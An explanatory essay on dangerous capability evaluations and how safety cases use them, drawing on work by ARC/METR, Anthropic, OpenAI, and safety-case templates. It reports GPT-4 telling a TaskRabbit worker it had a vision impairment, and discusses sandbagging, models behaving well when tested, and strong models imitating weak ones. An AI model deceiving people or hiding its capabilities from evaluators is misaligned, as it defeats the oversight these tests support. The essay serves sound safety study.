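# Dangerous capability evaluations as evidence in AI safety cases

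## Dangerous capability evaluations in 2023 and what a safety case is

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to extreme harm, such as advanced hacking or helping to build a weapon. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Both ideas matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train on very large amounts of text and other data. Developers need to test these models because they don't program each ability individually. Abilities emerge during training, and some of them surprise the developers. For example, a model that learned to repair software may turn out to be good at breaking into it.

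In 2023 researchers proposed testing frontier models for dangerous abilities and using the results to decide whether to continue training a model and whether to release it. In 2024 a second group of papers described using the same results as evidence in a safety case. This is harder because a single instance of dangerous behavior is enough to raise concern, while supporting a claim of safety requires finding no such behavior and then explaining why its absence from the tests means that the danger is absent.

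### Whether a model could do harm, and whether it would

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of tests for AI models. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model is able to cause extreme harm, while alignment evaluations test its propensity to use its abilities harmfully, for instance by pursuing goals that nobody gave it or by resisting shutdown.

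Testers handle a model's refusals differently in capability and alignment evaluations. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude on tasks that included a phishing attack on a consenting student. Both companies had trained their models to refuse unethical requests, so refusals kept interrupting the runs, and the testers edited them out. They replaced the model's statement that it could not complete the task with a promise to make a plan, then let it continue. In one phishing run they did this ten times, for roughly 6% of the model's actions. Those refusals would have been a finding in an alignment evaluation, but the testers wanted to know what the model could do if it did not refuse, or if somebody had trained the refusals out.

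In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a magazine interview from June 2023, Beth Barnes, the head of the team that tested GPT-4, gave her reasons for not relying on refusals alone. She said that alignment was not yet good enough to be a significant factor in keeping models safe. Testers can try only a tiny number of prompts compared with what the public will try, and a more advanced model might be aware of the test and say whatever would get it released. If a model lacks a dangerous ability, nobody has to determine how it would use that ability. Later papers called this reasoning the inability argument, and it accounts for much of the appeal of capability testing.

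### Test results as an alarm

Shevlane and twenty co-authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities and institutes, published their paper in May 2023. They defined extreme risks by scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states. They left out harm from models that do important work badly and "structural" risks, which depend mostly on how AI interacts with the wider economy and society, because testing a model reveals less about those.

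They listed nine capabilities and did not claim the list was complete. Cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, and weapons acquisition are ways of attacking or influencing people. Long-horizon planning means carrying out many dependent steps and adapting when something goes wrong. AI development means building new AI systems or making existing ones more dangerous. A model with situational awareness can tell whether it is being trained, tested or used, and can behave differently in each case. Self-proliferation is a model's ability to break out of the system it runs on, earn money, buy computing power and use that power to run further AI systems.

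A model does not need all nine capabilities to cause extreme harm. Shevlane and colleagues expected the worst scenarios to combine several, and they noted that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply a missing one. This makes it harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks a particular capability. Their strict rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned.

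The paper then lays out a route from test result to decision. Results come from the developer's own staff, from outside researchers with access to the model, and from independent auditors. They feed a risk assessment, which in turn informs what the developer does:

- **Training.** Before a large training run, the developer tests weaker models and tries to forecast how the large one will turn out. It tests again at intervals during the run. If the results are worrying enough, it delays or pauses, finds out where the ability came from, changes the training method, or settles for a smaller model.
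- **Deployment.** A second risk assessment covers whether to release the model at all and with what guardrails. Release should be gradual, and testing should continue afterwards, because users find new ways to use a model and developers keep changing it.
- **Transparency.** The developer reports alarming findings to other developers or regulators, and shares its risk assessments with outsiders before release.
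- **Security.** Models that may have dangerous abilities need isolation, close monitoring and protection against theft and tampering, including by insiders.

Nearly all the concrete instructions in this scheme cover what a developer should do after a bad result, such as finding that a model can hack. The scheme gives little guidance on what a developer may conclude if the model turns out not to be able to. Shevlane and colleagues do discuss reaching high confidence that a model is not dangerous, but as part of a process of alignment assurance that they hoped would be developed and expected to be the most difficult part to build.

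The paper's list of things a developer might share before release includes a risk assessment with the evaluation results and "the developer's justification for why the deployment is safe given those results". The results here serve as premises in an argument for safety, no longer only as a warning of danger. The main text does not explain how to write such a justification or what would make it a good one. Much of the safety case literature of 2024 can be read as an attempt to fill that gap.

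The same paper listed six limitations of evaluation. First, risk depends on things outside the model, such as tools that do not exist yet. Second, nobody can foresee every route to harm. Third, some properties are hard to find by testing. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step improved its performance significantly, and a model with enough situational awareness could behave well on purpose while being tested. Fourth, some abilities appear only at larger scale, so they cannot be forecast from smaller models. Fifth, the external auditing profession was immature. Sixth, people may trust the results too much and release a risky model. The paper also listed separate hazards, one of which is that a developer could train a model to do well on the safety tests themselves, much as Volkswagen rigged its emissions results. The tests would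 then no longer indicate anything about risk.

Most of these limitations weaken a reassuring result far more than an alarming one. If a tester watches a model break into a server, an undiscovered prompting trick doesn't change the fact that it can. But if the model fails, it might have succeeded with that trick, which seriously weakens any claim that the failure proves the model is safe. An alarming result can also be false, when the test is easier than the real crime, but that is a different problem, and the error does less harm.

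### GPT-4 and autonomous replication

A prominent evaluation that found no dangerous capability had already been published. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested whether the model could replicate autonomously, that is, set up copies of itself, acquire money and computing power, and keep running without human help.

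OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes ARC's set-up in a footnote. A language model on its own only produces text, so ARC put it inside a simple program, an early example of scaffolding, that let it run code, reason in writing before acting, and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a rented server with a small amount of money, could earn more, copy itself and become harder to stop. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, making sensible high-level plans, hiding its traces on the server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs.

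In the famous TaskRabbit example, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. The model had human help. ARC Evals explained in a later note that, at that stage, humans were allowed to help the model when it got stuck for reasons that seemed trivial, so as to explore abilities just beyond its reach. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls the handoff to other people heavily engineered, with a human suggesting and facilitating the model's actions.

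The overall finding was that GPT-4 was ineffective at autonomous replication, but OpenAI added two caveats. First, ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task), and OpenAI acknowledged that fine-tuning could change its performance. Second, ARC tested earlier versions than the one released to the public. The final version had improvements, including a longer context (the amount of text a model can work with at once) and better problem-solving, that were relevant to some of the factors that had limited the earlier versions.

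To conclude from the test that GPT-4 was safe in this respect, a reader had to make four further assumptions. The first was that the released model would fail where its weaker predecessors had failed, and the second was that it would still fail after someone fine-tuned it for the purpose. The third was that a model that failed a handful of chosen tasks would also fail to survive on the open internet. The fourth was that a model unable to replicate could not cause the harm that made people worry about power-seeking AI. All four may well have been true of GPT-4, but OpenAI did not argue for them in its account of the test. It released the model even though it wrote that ARC would need further experiments, with the final model and ARC's own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the first two.

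The team had more of an argument than the report included. Barnes described in her interview how they had tried to make up for the missing fine-tuning by hand. They corrected mistakes that they thought fine-tuning could remove, such as hallucinations, and checked whether the model then succeeded. Sometimes they had the model produce several options and let a person pick the most promising. A person also stood in for the web browser that the model lacked, because the team was fairly confident that such tools would soon be available. Although this help made the CAPTCHA story less impressive, it is a real reason to take the negative result seriously, since the model fell short even with assistance. This argument became public three months after the release, in a magazine.

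The fuller study by Kinniment and colleagues stated one of the missing steps. They built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each the same twelve tasks. They chose tasks that were easier than replication, and were fairly confident that any agent able to replicate in messy real conditions would solve most or all of them. The agents solved only the easiest, so by this reasoning they were far from able to replicate. In the phishing run, an agent took more than a hundred actions and wrote a plausible email, but it had researched a different person with the same name as the target.

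Even so, the researchers said their results did not put an upper limit on the risk from a model. They had measured four particular agents, and better scaffolding or fine-tuning of the same models could produce more dangerous ones. They also did not think the tests gave good assurance about the next generation of models unless developers also tested during training. *ARC Evals new report*, an announcement on the Alignment Forum, concludes more narrowly that casual users without access to fine-tuning seemed highly unlikely to come close to the replication threshold with those versions of the models. This conclusion is more useful than the word "ineffective" because it includes the conditions under which it applies.

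Results continued to be reported with little detail. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives a score of 0% on replication tasks over 100 trials, though the model completed some of the substeps. If the trials were independent attempts at a single task, this result would put the true success rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence, for that model with those tools. More trials with the same set-up could not show how the model would do with better tools or after fine-tuning for the purpose.

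### The threshold policies of late 2023

Within months, two companies had written rules that linked test results to obligations. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens, and required stricter precautions at each. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic highlighted its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not follow the safety procedures that its models' abilities called for. It had not yet written the measures for the higher levels, and acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* an element of "building the airplane while flying it". OpenAI followed in December with a scorecard. It would rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI touts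 ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company could deploy a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. The first categories were cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI was to test models fine-tuned for dangerous capabilities, which ARC had lacked, and repeat the tests at least every time effective training compute doubled. Both companies have since rewritten these policies.

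A capability threshold of this kind is a level of ability above which a model needs further safeguards. A developer can use it to decide from a test result whether to add safeguards, without explaining why a model just below the threshold is safe enough. The developer could follow its own policy exactly and still have set the threshold in the wrong place.

### What a safety case is

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety case must supply that missing justification. The developer has to show that it kept to its framework and explain why doing so avoids unacceptable risk, including why the thresholds are set where they are.

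Safety cases are much older than frontier AI. They emerged in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had traditionally proved a system safe by showing that it followed specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not encourage companies to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases were the alternative, and they are now common in nuclear power, aviation, defence and autonomous vehicles. The developer usually writes the safety case before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator makes the decision.

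A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false. The top-level claim is the one the whole case is meant to establish, for example that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if its developer deploys it in a certain way. Evidence is what people have measured, tested or documented. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence, through smaller claims, to the top-level claim. Buhl and colleagues add the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds, and insist that the top-level claim be about an outcome. "We tested the system with the best available methods" would not qualify, because it describes a process and can be true of an unsafe system.

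Suppose a town wants to open an old footbridge for a weekend festival. An engineer loads the deck with nine tonnes of water barrels, and nothing cracks. This test result alone does little to show that the bridge will be safe during the festival. Her safety case makes the top-level claim that the bridge is safe for up to sixty people at a time during the festival. Two smaller claims support it: the deck can carry sixty people, and no more than sixty will be on it at once. The barrel test is evidence for the first, since sixty people at a generous 100 kilograms each weigh six tonnes. The evidence for the second is a rota of stewards with counters at both ends.

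Writing out the case this way shows where it could fail. Barrels stand still, but people near a bandstand may dance in time, so the step from barrels to festival-goers also assumes that a moving crowd strains the deck no more than the barrels did. Safety case authors call this kind of assumption a side-claim, because it sits beside a step in the argument and must hold for that step to be valid. A reviewer who doubts the assumption has found what the literature calls a defeater, even if they accept the result of the barrel test. The case also depends on the stewards being present, so it no longer covers the bridge on Monday, when they have gone home.

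A safety case starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe, and the developer has to give convincing reasons to think otherwise. This is its sharpest difference from using evaluations as an alarm, where release goes ahead unless a test finds a dangerous capability. A careless test then helps the developer because it finds less. In a safety case, the same test weakens the argument the developer needs for release, so the developer has a reason to improve it. Barnes was already leaning this way in 2023, when she hoped that AI companies would take over more of the work of arguing that their models fell below the danger threshold, with allowance for better tools and techniques developed after release.

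Buhl and colleagues cite safety researchers who argue that an adequate safety case is very difficult to write and to review, so the document ends up giving a false sense of assurance. This is the overtrust worry again, and a tidy diagram of claims could plausibly make it worse. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work. Most practitioners believe they do, and their opinion carries some weight, but they have also invested in the method.

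Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a current frontier model in which risk counts as unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more reaches one in ten million a year. The case covers a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding and a limited amount of further training, after which the developer has to write a new one. It argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried, and dangerous capability evaluations supply much of the evidence. Buhl and colleagues offered this as an illustration and did not claim that a case built on it would be sound. Even if the model fails every trial, estimating a yearly chance of catastrophe from its success rate on test tasks requires many further claims about attackers, targets and what more skilled people might get the model to do.

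## How a failed test is made to support a claim of safety

Two months after Shevlane and colleagues described their scheme, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed safety standards that a government could impose on frontier developers. They asked for thorough risk assessments "informed by evaluations of dangerous capabilities and controllability", where controllability means how reliably a model does what its user or developer intends. The assessment would determine how the model could be released. A model extremely unlikely to cause severe harm, even after substantial improvements following release, would need no extra restrictions. If testers had found no severe risk but notable uncertainty remained, the developer would keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) away from high-risk parties and watch for problems. After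 perhaps twelve months without clear evidence of severe risk, these restrictions could be lifted.

In both cases the testers have found nothing severe, but the cases differ in how much anyone can conclude from that. Anderljung and colleagues offered little guidance on this beyond waiting. They wanted evaluations to give strong evidence when a model has dangerous capabilities, but their list of desirable qualities doesn't include an equivalent for showing that a model lacks them.

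In *Safety Cases* (March 2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues called the phrase about evaluations vague, along with a proposed California bill that called for a "positive safety determination" from developers. They asked what core assumptions lie behind the evaluations and how a developer should combine evaluations with other evidence. This is a little hard on a paper about regulatory design, but a developer who reports that a model failed a hacking test does still have to explain why the failure makes the model safe.

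### What a success proves and a failure does not

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model's success on a test sets a lower bound on its capabilities, but a failure sets no upper bound. The claim that a model cannot do something covers every combination of prompts, tools and training that anyone might use while the model is available, and testers try only a few of them.

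One example is CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests for finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflow vulnerabilities, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. With new scaffolding from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when given several. A safety case that used the 5% figure as the model's ability would have understated it by a factor of fourteen.

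Barnett and Thiergart accept that a failed test can support a claim of safety in one case. When the concern is misuse by people, evaluators only have to find what an attacker could get out of the model, so their failure is informative if they are reliably better at this than the attackers. Barnett and Thiergart consider this possible in principle but extremely challenging, and they do not think current evaluations achieve it. It is harder still when the attacker is a nation state or has the model's weights. The argument also doesn't cover a misaligned model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human had discovered.

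*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a single-author preprint, proves a version of the asymmetry that covers models hiding what they can do. The proof describes each agent by the inputs it cannot tell apart. P(s) is what the agent perceives when it receives input s. The agent's reply depends on the input only through P(s), so if P(s) = P(t), it must answer s and t in the same way. An agent that can distinguish the two inputs may answer them differently, or may answer as if it saw no difference. Similarly, someone with normal sight can give a colour-blind person's answers on a colour-blindness test, but a colour-blind person who sees enough of the test plates will eventually miss a figure.

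On tests that the evaluator can grade, behaviour can therefore show that a model draws certain distinctions but never that it draws no others. A strong model that exactly imitates a weak one gives the same replies, so an evaluator who sees only replies cannot know which is taking the test. Mahran concludes that an inability argument based on behaviour alone must assume that the model cooperates. The theorem concerns only the ability to distinguish inputs, which a task may require but which does not guarantee success at it. Mahran also counts a fine-tuned model as a different agent from the original, so the theorem does not rule out that fine-tuning could break the imitation.

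### The six premises of the inability argument

Clymer and colleagues wrote down the premises that would connect a failed test to a claim of safety. Their version relies on a red team, a group that looks for ways to cause harm with a system so that the developer learns of them first. The argument has six parts:

1. The red team has identified strategies by which users or the AI systems themselves could cause unacceptable outcomes if nothing restricted the systems, for instance if anyone could download them.
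2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system that cannot do the tasks cannot carry out the strategies either.
3. The systems fail the proxy tasks even after the developer fine-tunes them to succeed.
4. Fine-tuning reliably draws out whatever ability the systems have to do the tasks.
5. The systems will remain incapable throughout the deployment window, the period that the safety case covers, even as they learn or as people modify them.
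6. The red team is sufficiently competitive with users and the AI systems at finding harmful strategies.

Testers directly observe only that the systems fail the tasks after fine-tuning. The argument from this failure to safety is that any system able to carry out the harmful plan could do the tasks, and these systems cannot do them, so they cannot carry out the plan. The argument is logically valid, so a critic has to dispute one of its premises.

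Testers who want a test to serve as an alarm choose a task so close to the real crime that success would be frightening. An inability argument instead needs a task that any system capable of the crime would find easy, because failing an easy task is stronger evidence of inability. Clymer and colleagues give three examples: scoring above 50% on a set of questions related to bioweapon development, opening an account on the online labour marketplace Mechanical Turk, and spotting authentication flaws from a list of relevant information. They did not claim that these tasks would be sufficient in a real safety case, and a model might well support itself online without opening a Mechanical Turk account.

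Red teams use fine-tuning to answer the objection that a model failed a test only because it was prompted badly. Team members do the tasks themselves, train the model on records of their work, and test it again. Clymer and colleagues called this the gold standard for inability arguments, but acknowledged that researchers did not yet understand its assumptions well.

Models can also change after the test. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that at first cannot help develop a biological weapon, but then learns from hundreds of conversations with biology professors and works out steps it had been missing. A developer can keep testing after release, but this helps only while it can still withdraw the model, which it cannot do once the weights have been stolen or published. But an inability argument by definition holds even for a system that anyone can download. For such a system, the developer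 would have to forecast later improvements and show that the model is too far from the dangerous ability for them to matter.

Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of safety argument, using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber is an infant in an inability argument, is in jail in a control argument, and does not steal in a trustworthiness argument. In a deference argument, the head of the security service vouches for the diamond, as a credible AI adviser might one day vouch for other AI systems. They expected developers to rely on these arguments in that order as systems became more powerful. The categories overlap, since a control argument has to show that users and models are unable to get around the safeguards. But if a developer can establish inability without safeguards, it doesn't need the other three arguments. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation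 Safety Evaluations* (2025) rejects the view that testing can stop at that point, because testing how often the safeguarded model refuses dangerous requests also helps a developer judge whether its safeguards will remain effective as models become more capable.

### How good the argument can be

Clymer and colleagues used their own judgement to rate dangerous capability evaluations, their example of an inability argument, on three scales. They rated practicality as strong, meaning that the argument needs no fundamental research and that a frontier company could implement it within a year. In the detailed discussion they lowered this to "moderate - strong", because working out the assumptions behind fine-tuning could take significant research.

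They also rated the argument's maximum strength as strong, meaning that it could bring the risk of catastrophe below an acceptable level, for example a probability of 0.1% over the deployment window, without help from any other argument. The rating applies to the best case, in which the model is far from dangerous, and their example is GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-4. Even then, they thought it difficult to rule out that better scaffolding would make a system dangerous, so they asked for a large margin.

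The paper rates the inability argument as weak on scalability, meaning that it stops being even moderately strong before AI systems can automate half of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in at least one of the ten largest economies. Systems that useful would probably have some of the abilities that the tests measure, such as earning enough on the internet to keep copies of themselves running. An inability argument is therefore easiest to make for less capable systems, which people worry about less.

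*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) is a later example of developers and researchers looking beyond inability arguments. Its safety case builds on an earlier inability case from Google DeepMind but relies heavily on control mechanisms and other safeguards. The authors judged that many of the objections they had collected would defeat a safety case based on inability alone, and they saw strong reasons to remove the inability argument.

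### One branch of a cyber safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, November 2024) sets out the full structure of a safety case for one kind of danger, offensive cyber capability. It shows where each piece of evidence belongs, which a list of premises does not. Its authors came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. They chose cyber because its near-term risks were relatively well established and researchers understood the possible routes to harm better than in other areas.

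The template provides a diagram of claims in which each claim rests on more specific ones, down to claims that evidence can support directly. It contains no results from a real model. Its "AI System" is hypothetical, and its sample claim about a test score has no number in it.

The argument relies mostly on two kinds of step, each of which depends on an assumption called its side-claim. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, on the assumption that the parts cover the whole. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing, on the assumption that they are similar enough. In the footbridge example, the engineer used decomposition when she divided the safety of the bridge into the strength of the deck and the size of the crowd, and substitution when she used barrels in place of people.

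The highest claim is that the system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. Goemans and colleagues put this claim outside their scope but showed how it would split into claims about cyber risk, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and other domains. The split relies on a side-claim that the developer has identified every major domain and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. Goemans and colleagues expected developers to support this side-claim with outside assessments, including by governments.

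Goemans and colleagues set no number for "unacceptable". A month earlier, two of them, Buhl and Schuett, had helped write the sketch with a limit of one in ten million a year. Goemans and colleagues argued that linking test scores to such a figure would suggest more rigour than anyone could yet deliver. This seems right, but as they acknowledged, it leaves reviewers to interpret "unacceptable".

The next claim in the branch is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template splits this into a claim about conventional attacks, which use well-understood techniques that defenders currently observe, and a claim about novel attacks, which would use methods still unknown. A developer can list the most relevant conventional attacks and test for them. For novel attacks, the template instead uses evidence that the developer monitors the model's use and the wider threat landscape,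 has a procedure for revising the safety case, and can take the model offline quickly in an emergency.

None of this shows that the model lacks any particular capability. For novel attacks, the so-called inability argument depends on the developer noticing trouble and reacting in time, which makes it closer to a control argument. A developer that has published the weights cannot take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues knew of this problem and left it to whoever writes a full safety case. They also noted that no earlier release of a language model had led to novel attacks.

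The side-claim here is that every relevant attack is either conventional or novel. Goemans and colleagues assume this without evidence, arguing that it is true by logic because the two categories are opposites. But their definitions can leave an attack out of both categories. If a researcher has published a technique that nobody has yet used against a real target, it is not conventional, because defenders don't currently observe it, and it is not novel, because it is already known. Defining "novel" as everything that is not conventional would fix the logic, but it would also move more attacks into the part of the argument that testing does not cover.

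The argument next divides conventional attacks into risk models, each with a threat actor, a method and a target, and develops one of them in full. The actor is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The method is to discover and exploit vulnerabilities, and the target is critical national infrastructure such as energy or water supply. The claim is that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above. An apprentice has the same budget but one to three years of professional experience. The full scale of threat actors has seven tiers, the highest being a well-resourced nation state that may spend between $10 million and $1 billion on one operation.

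Uplift in this template means moving to a higher tier. Help that makes the data analyst better, but not as good as an apprentice, doesn't count. Neither does help that lets an attacker carry out many more attacks of the same quality. Goemans and colleagues list the scale and frequency of attacks as a subject for further research.

A developer cannot test every combination of actor, method and target. The paper recommends evaluating at least the easiest risk models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities, because a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning is sensible as long as what is easy for people is also easy for models. The side-claim is that the developer has chosen the right risk models, which the paper proposes supporting with work by recognised outside bodies or an external check of the developer's own analysis.

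To test the claim directly, a developer would have to let amateurs attack a real power grid. The safety case instead uses substitution, replacing the attack with two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. The solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system, so a computer can mark the answer.

The step holds only if failing the suites implies that this risk model is of no concern, and the authors give this side-claim its own branch of the argument. The branch covers whether the tasks adequately predict real hacking and whether the threshold score is adequate, with experiments and expert judgement as evidence for both. A further side-claim states that nothing else about the tasks matters. The authors leave it unsupported, even though they had just pointed out that skills interact, so combining the scores from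 separate tasks may not capture the full range of what a model can do in the real world.

To set the threshold, the developer has to know how people perform without the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the discovery suite has 40 challenges. Non-experts with only internet search solve 6 of them and apprentices solve 15, so the threshold is 15. A model that solves 9 by itself is well below the threshold. But if those 9 are all different from the 6 that a non-expert can solve, a non-expert with the model can solve 15, as many as an apprentice.

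The model's score alone therefore doesn't show what a person could do with it, and the template has a separate level for evaluation setups. In a human uplift experiment, people attempt the tasks with the model's help. This comes closest to testing the claim about the data analyst, but it is expensive, and volunteers may be less determined than real attackers. In an automated evaluation, the model works as an agent, either alone or with some help from a person. Goemans and colleagues want these tests as well, because an attacker with technical skills could build such an agent, and it might achieve more than the same attacker typing questions to the model. Expert opinion is the main support for the side-claim that the chosen setups adequately cover the risk model.

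The argument reaches a test result at this step. The sample claim is that the system did not score higher than the apprentice baseline on the discovery suite. The evidence is the score and an independent review to catch errors in how the testers ran or interpreted the evaluation. This step makes another substitution, using what the model scored in place of what it can do, and its side-claim is that the testers did not underelicit the model's capabilities.

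Goemans and colleagues split this last side-claim into two possible failures, "prosaic" underelicitation and sandbagging. (They label both this level and the one above it "Level 7".) In prosaic underelicitation, the testers' efforts fall short of what the attacker in the risk model could foreseeably achieve. Limited effort may be enough if the attacker is an amateur, but if it is a nation state, the testers need to use the best known methods. Goemans and colleagues assume, again without evidence, that these are the only key sources of underelicitation.

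Researchers were late to discover that GPT-3 did better with step-by-step prompting, which is a reason to doubt that a failed test shows a model lacks a capability. An early tester could not have been expected to know about this method, and the model was not sandbagging, but the test result would still have been too low.

Each unsupported side-claim is that a list of attack types, task features, or reasons for a misleading score is complete. More testing with the same lists would not strengthen these claims. Goemans and colleagues describe dealing with this kind of uncertainty as perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. They ask how many evaluation setups would be enough but do not offer a number.

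The branch also has no separate claim that the model will remain incapable later in the deployment window. Goemans and colleagues address later improvement indirectly, through cautious thresholds and monitoring of public leaderboards for new techniques. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues is clearer on this point because it includes a one-year allowance for improvement.

### Other ways to build the argument

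A developer can test for skills that a harmful act requires instead of testing tasks that resemble the act. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) applies the same notation to manipulation by AI models and separates direct from indirect inability arguments. A direct argument tests the manipulation itself, and a realistic test requires human participants. An indirect argument aims to show that the model lacks a skill it would need, such as strategic planning or an understanding of what other people believe. The developer must then also show that the skill is necessary. Shevlane and colleagues had already pointed out that a user or another AI system can sometimes supply a missing ability, so an indirect argument is probably weaker against misuse than against a model acting alone.

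In the cyber template, every claim is either true or false. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with probabilities, for models that might covertly pursue their own goals. The developer graphs the capabilities a harmful plan would require and how they depend on one another, designs tasks to test them, and estimates from the results how likely the model is to solve each task. It then combines these estimates into an overall probability that the model has the dangerous capability. This can support a claim about how likely an unacceptable outcome is if the model schemes. Because the estimate assumes the worst about the model's intentions, the developer doesn't have to show that they are good. However, the overall probability is only as reliable as the graph. Goemans and colleagues also suggested attaching probabilities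 to the claims in their cyber template, but left this for later work.

### Evidence and review

Someone other than the developer has to check the finished case. Buhl and colleagues say the reviewer should ask whether the smaller claims, if true, would imply the larger one, and whether the evidence adequately supports the smaller claims. They suggest verifying selected pieces of evidence, for instance by reproducing some of the capability evaluations. In the cyber branch, a reviewer with access to the model could rerun the two task suites to check the reported score, but this would not show whether the data analyst was the right attacker to worry about. Much of the review therefore consists of judging side-claims, and it requires people who know both hacking and AI.

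Buhl and colleagues write that the evidence in a safety case can include, besides test results, forecasts of how much a model's capabilities will improve after release, formal proofs, expert surveys, and documents such as an incident response plan. They identify two core difficulties for inability arguments: justifying which capabilities matter and where the thresholds lie, and measuring the model against those thresholds. Developers could already set thresholds using expert opinion, threat modelling, uplift studies and forecasting, but these methods were at an early stage. Experts also disagreed significantly about whether existing capability evaluations were valid. Buhl and colleagues still found it plausible that the available techniques were adequate for the systems of 2024.

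An internal safety team reviewing a safety case knows the model well but is not very independent, while an ethics board is more independent but may have less time and less hands-on experience. Buhl and colleagues also wanted outside organisations to supply evidence, answer specific questions or review the entire case. In other industries, errors and confirmation bias have seriously affected safety cases when the reviewers were not capable enough.

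Clymer and colleagues went further and recommended that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that the decision-maker hears both sides, as in a trial. The idea goes back to an inquiry into the crash of a British military aircraft, the RAF Nimrod MR2. The inquiry's author proposed turning safety cases into risk cases so that people would focus on finding possible failures. A risk case would suit the cyber template well, because the template's unsupported assumptions concern things the developer may not have thought of, and an opponent has more reason to look for them.

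Buhl and colleagues advised decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods were more robust. But they did not want developers to wait, and suggested that early cases could spell out the reasoning already present in published documents. They wrote that system cards, the reports that companies release alongside their models, "arguably already make inability arguments."

Goemans and colleagues want their template to "make explicit the implicit argument for safety" on which developers rely when they cite model evaluations. They do not claim that it guarantees safety, and they warn that some of the claims could turn out to be false and invalidate the conclusion. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which introduced the paper to a wider audience, also describes an "implicit argument" that people make whenever they cite capability evaluations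 as grounds for calling a system safe. On this view, a developer who cites a failed test as a reason for release already depends on claims about attackers, tasks and elicitation, whether or not anyone has written them down. The institute reported that discussing the template had revealed many concrete disagreements, and it asked developers to try the template on real systems.

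## Whether the threat scenarios and test tasks stand in for the real harm

In the cyber template's scenario, a data analyst with $1,000 attacks critical infrastructure, and hacking puzzles stand in for the attack. A developer who follows the template and reports that a model failed the puzzles still has to persuade a reviewer of two claims that the score doesn't support. The first is that the chosen attackers cover the routes to harm that matter. The second is that a model that fails the puzzles would be no help in a real attack.

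### Covering the routes to harm

Goemans and colleagues advise testing at least the easiest risk models, which assumes that every harder attack requires all the abilities the easiest one does. One reason to doubt this is that the easiest risk model has the least skilled attacker, and an AI model that is useless to a novice may still help an expert. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts can recognise a model's wrong answers and know what to ask next, while novices may not. A model that is right half the time could leave a student stuck and still save a virologist weeks of work. But experts also have less to gain because they can do more without help, so it is hard to predict which group benefits more. Luca Righetti, a senior author on that study, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that trials with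 expert teams would be substantially harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the task is new research.

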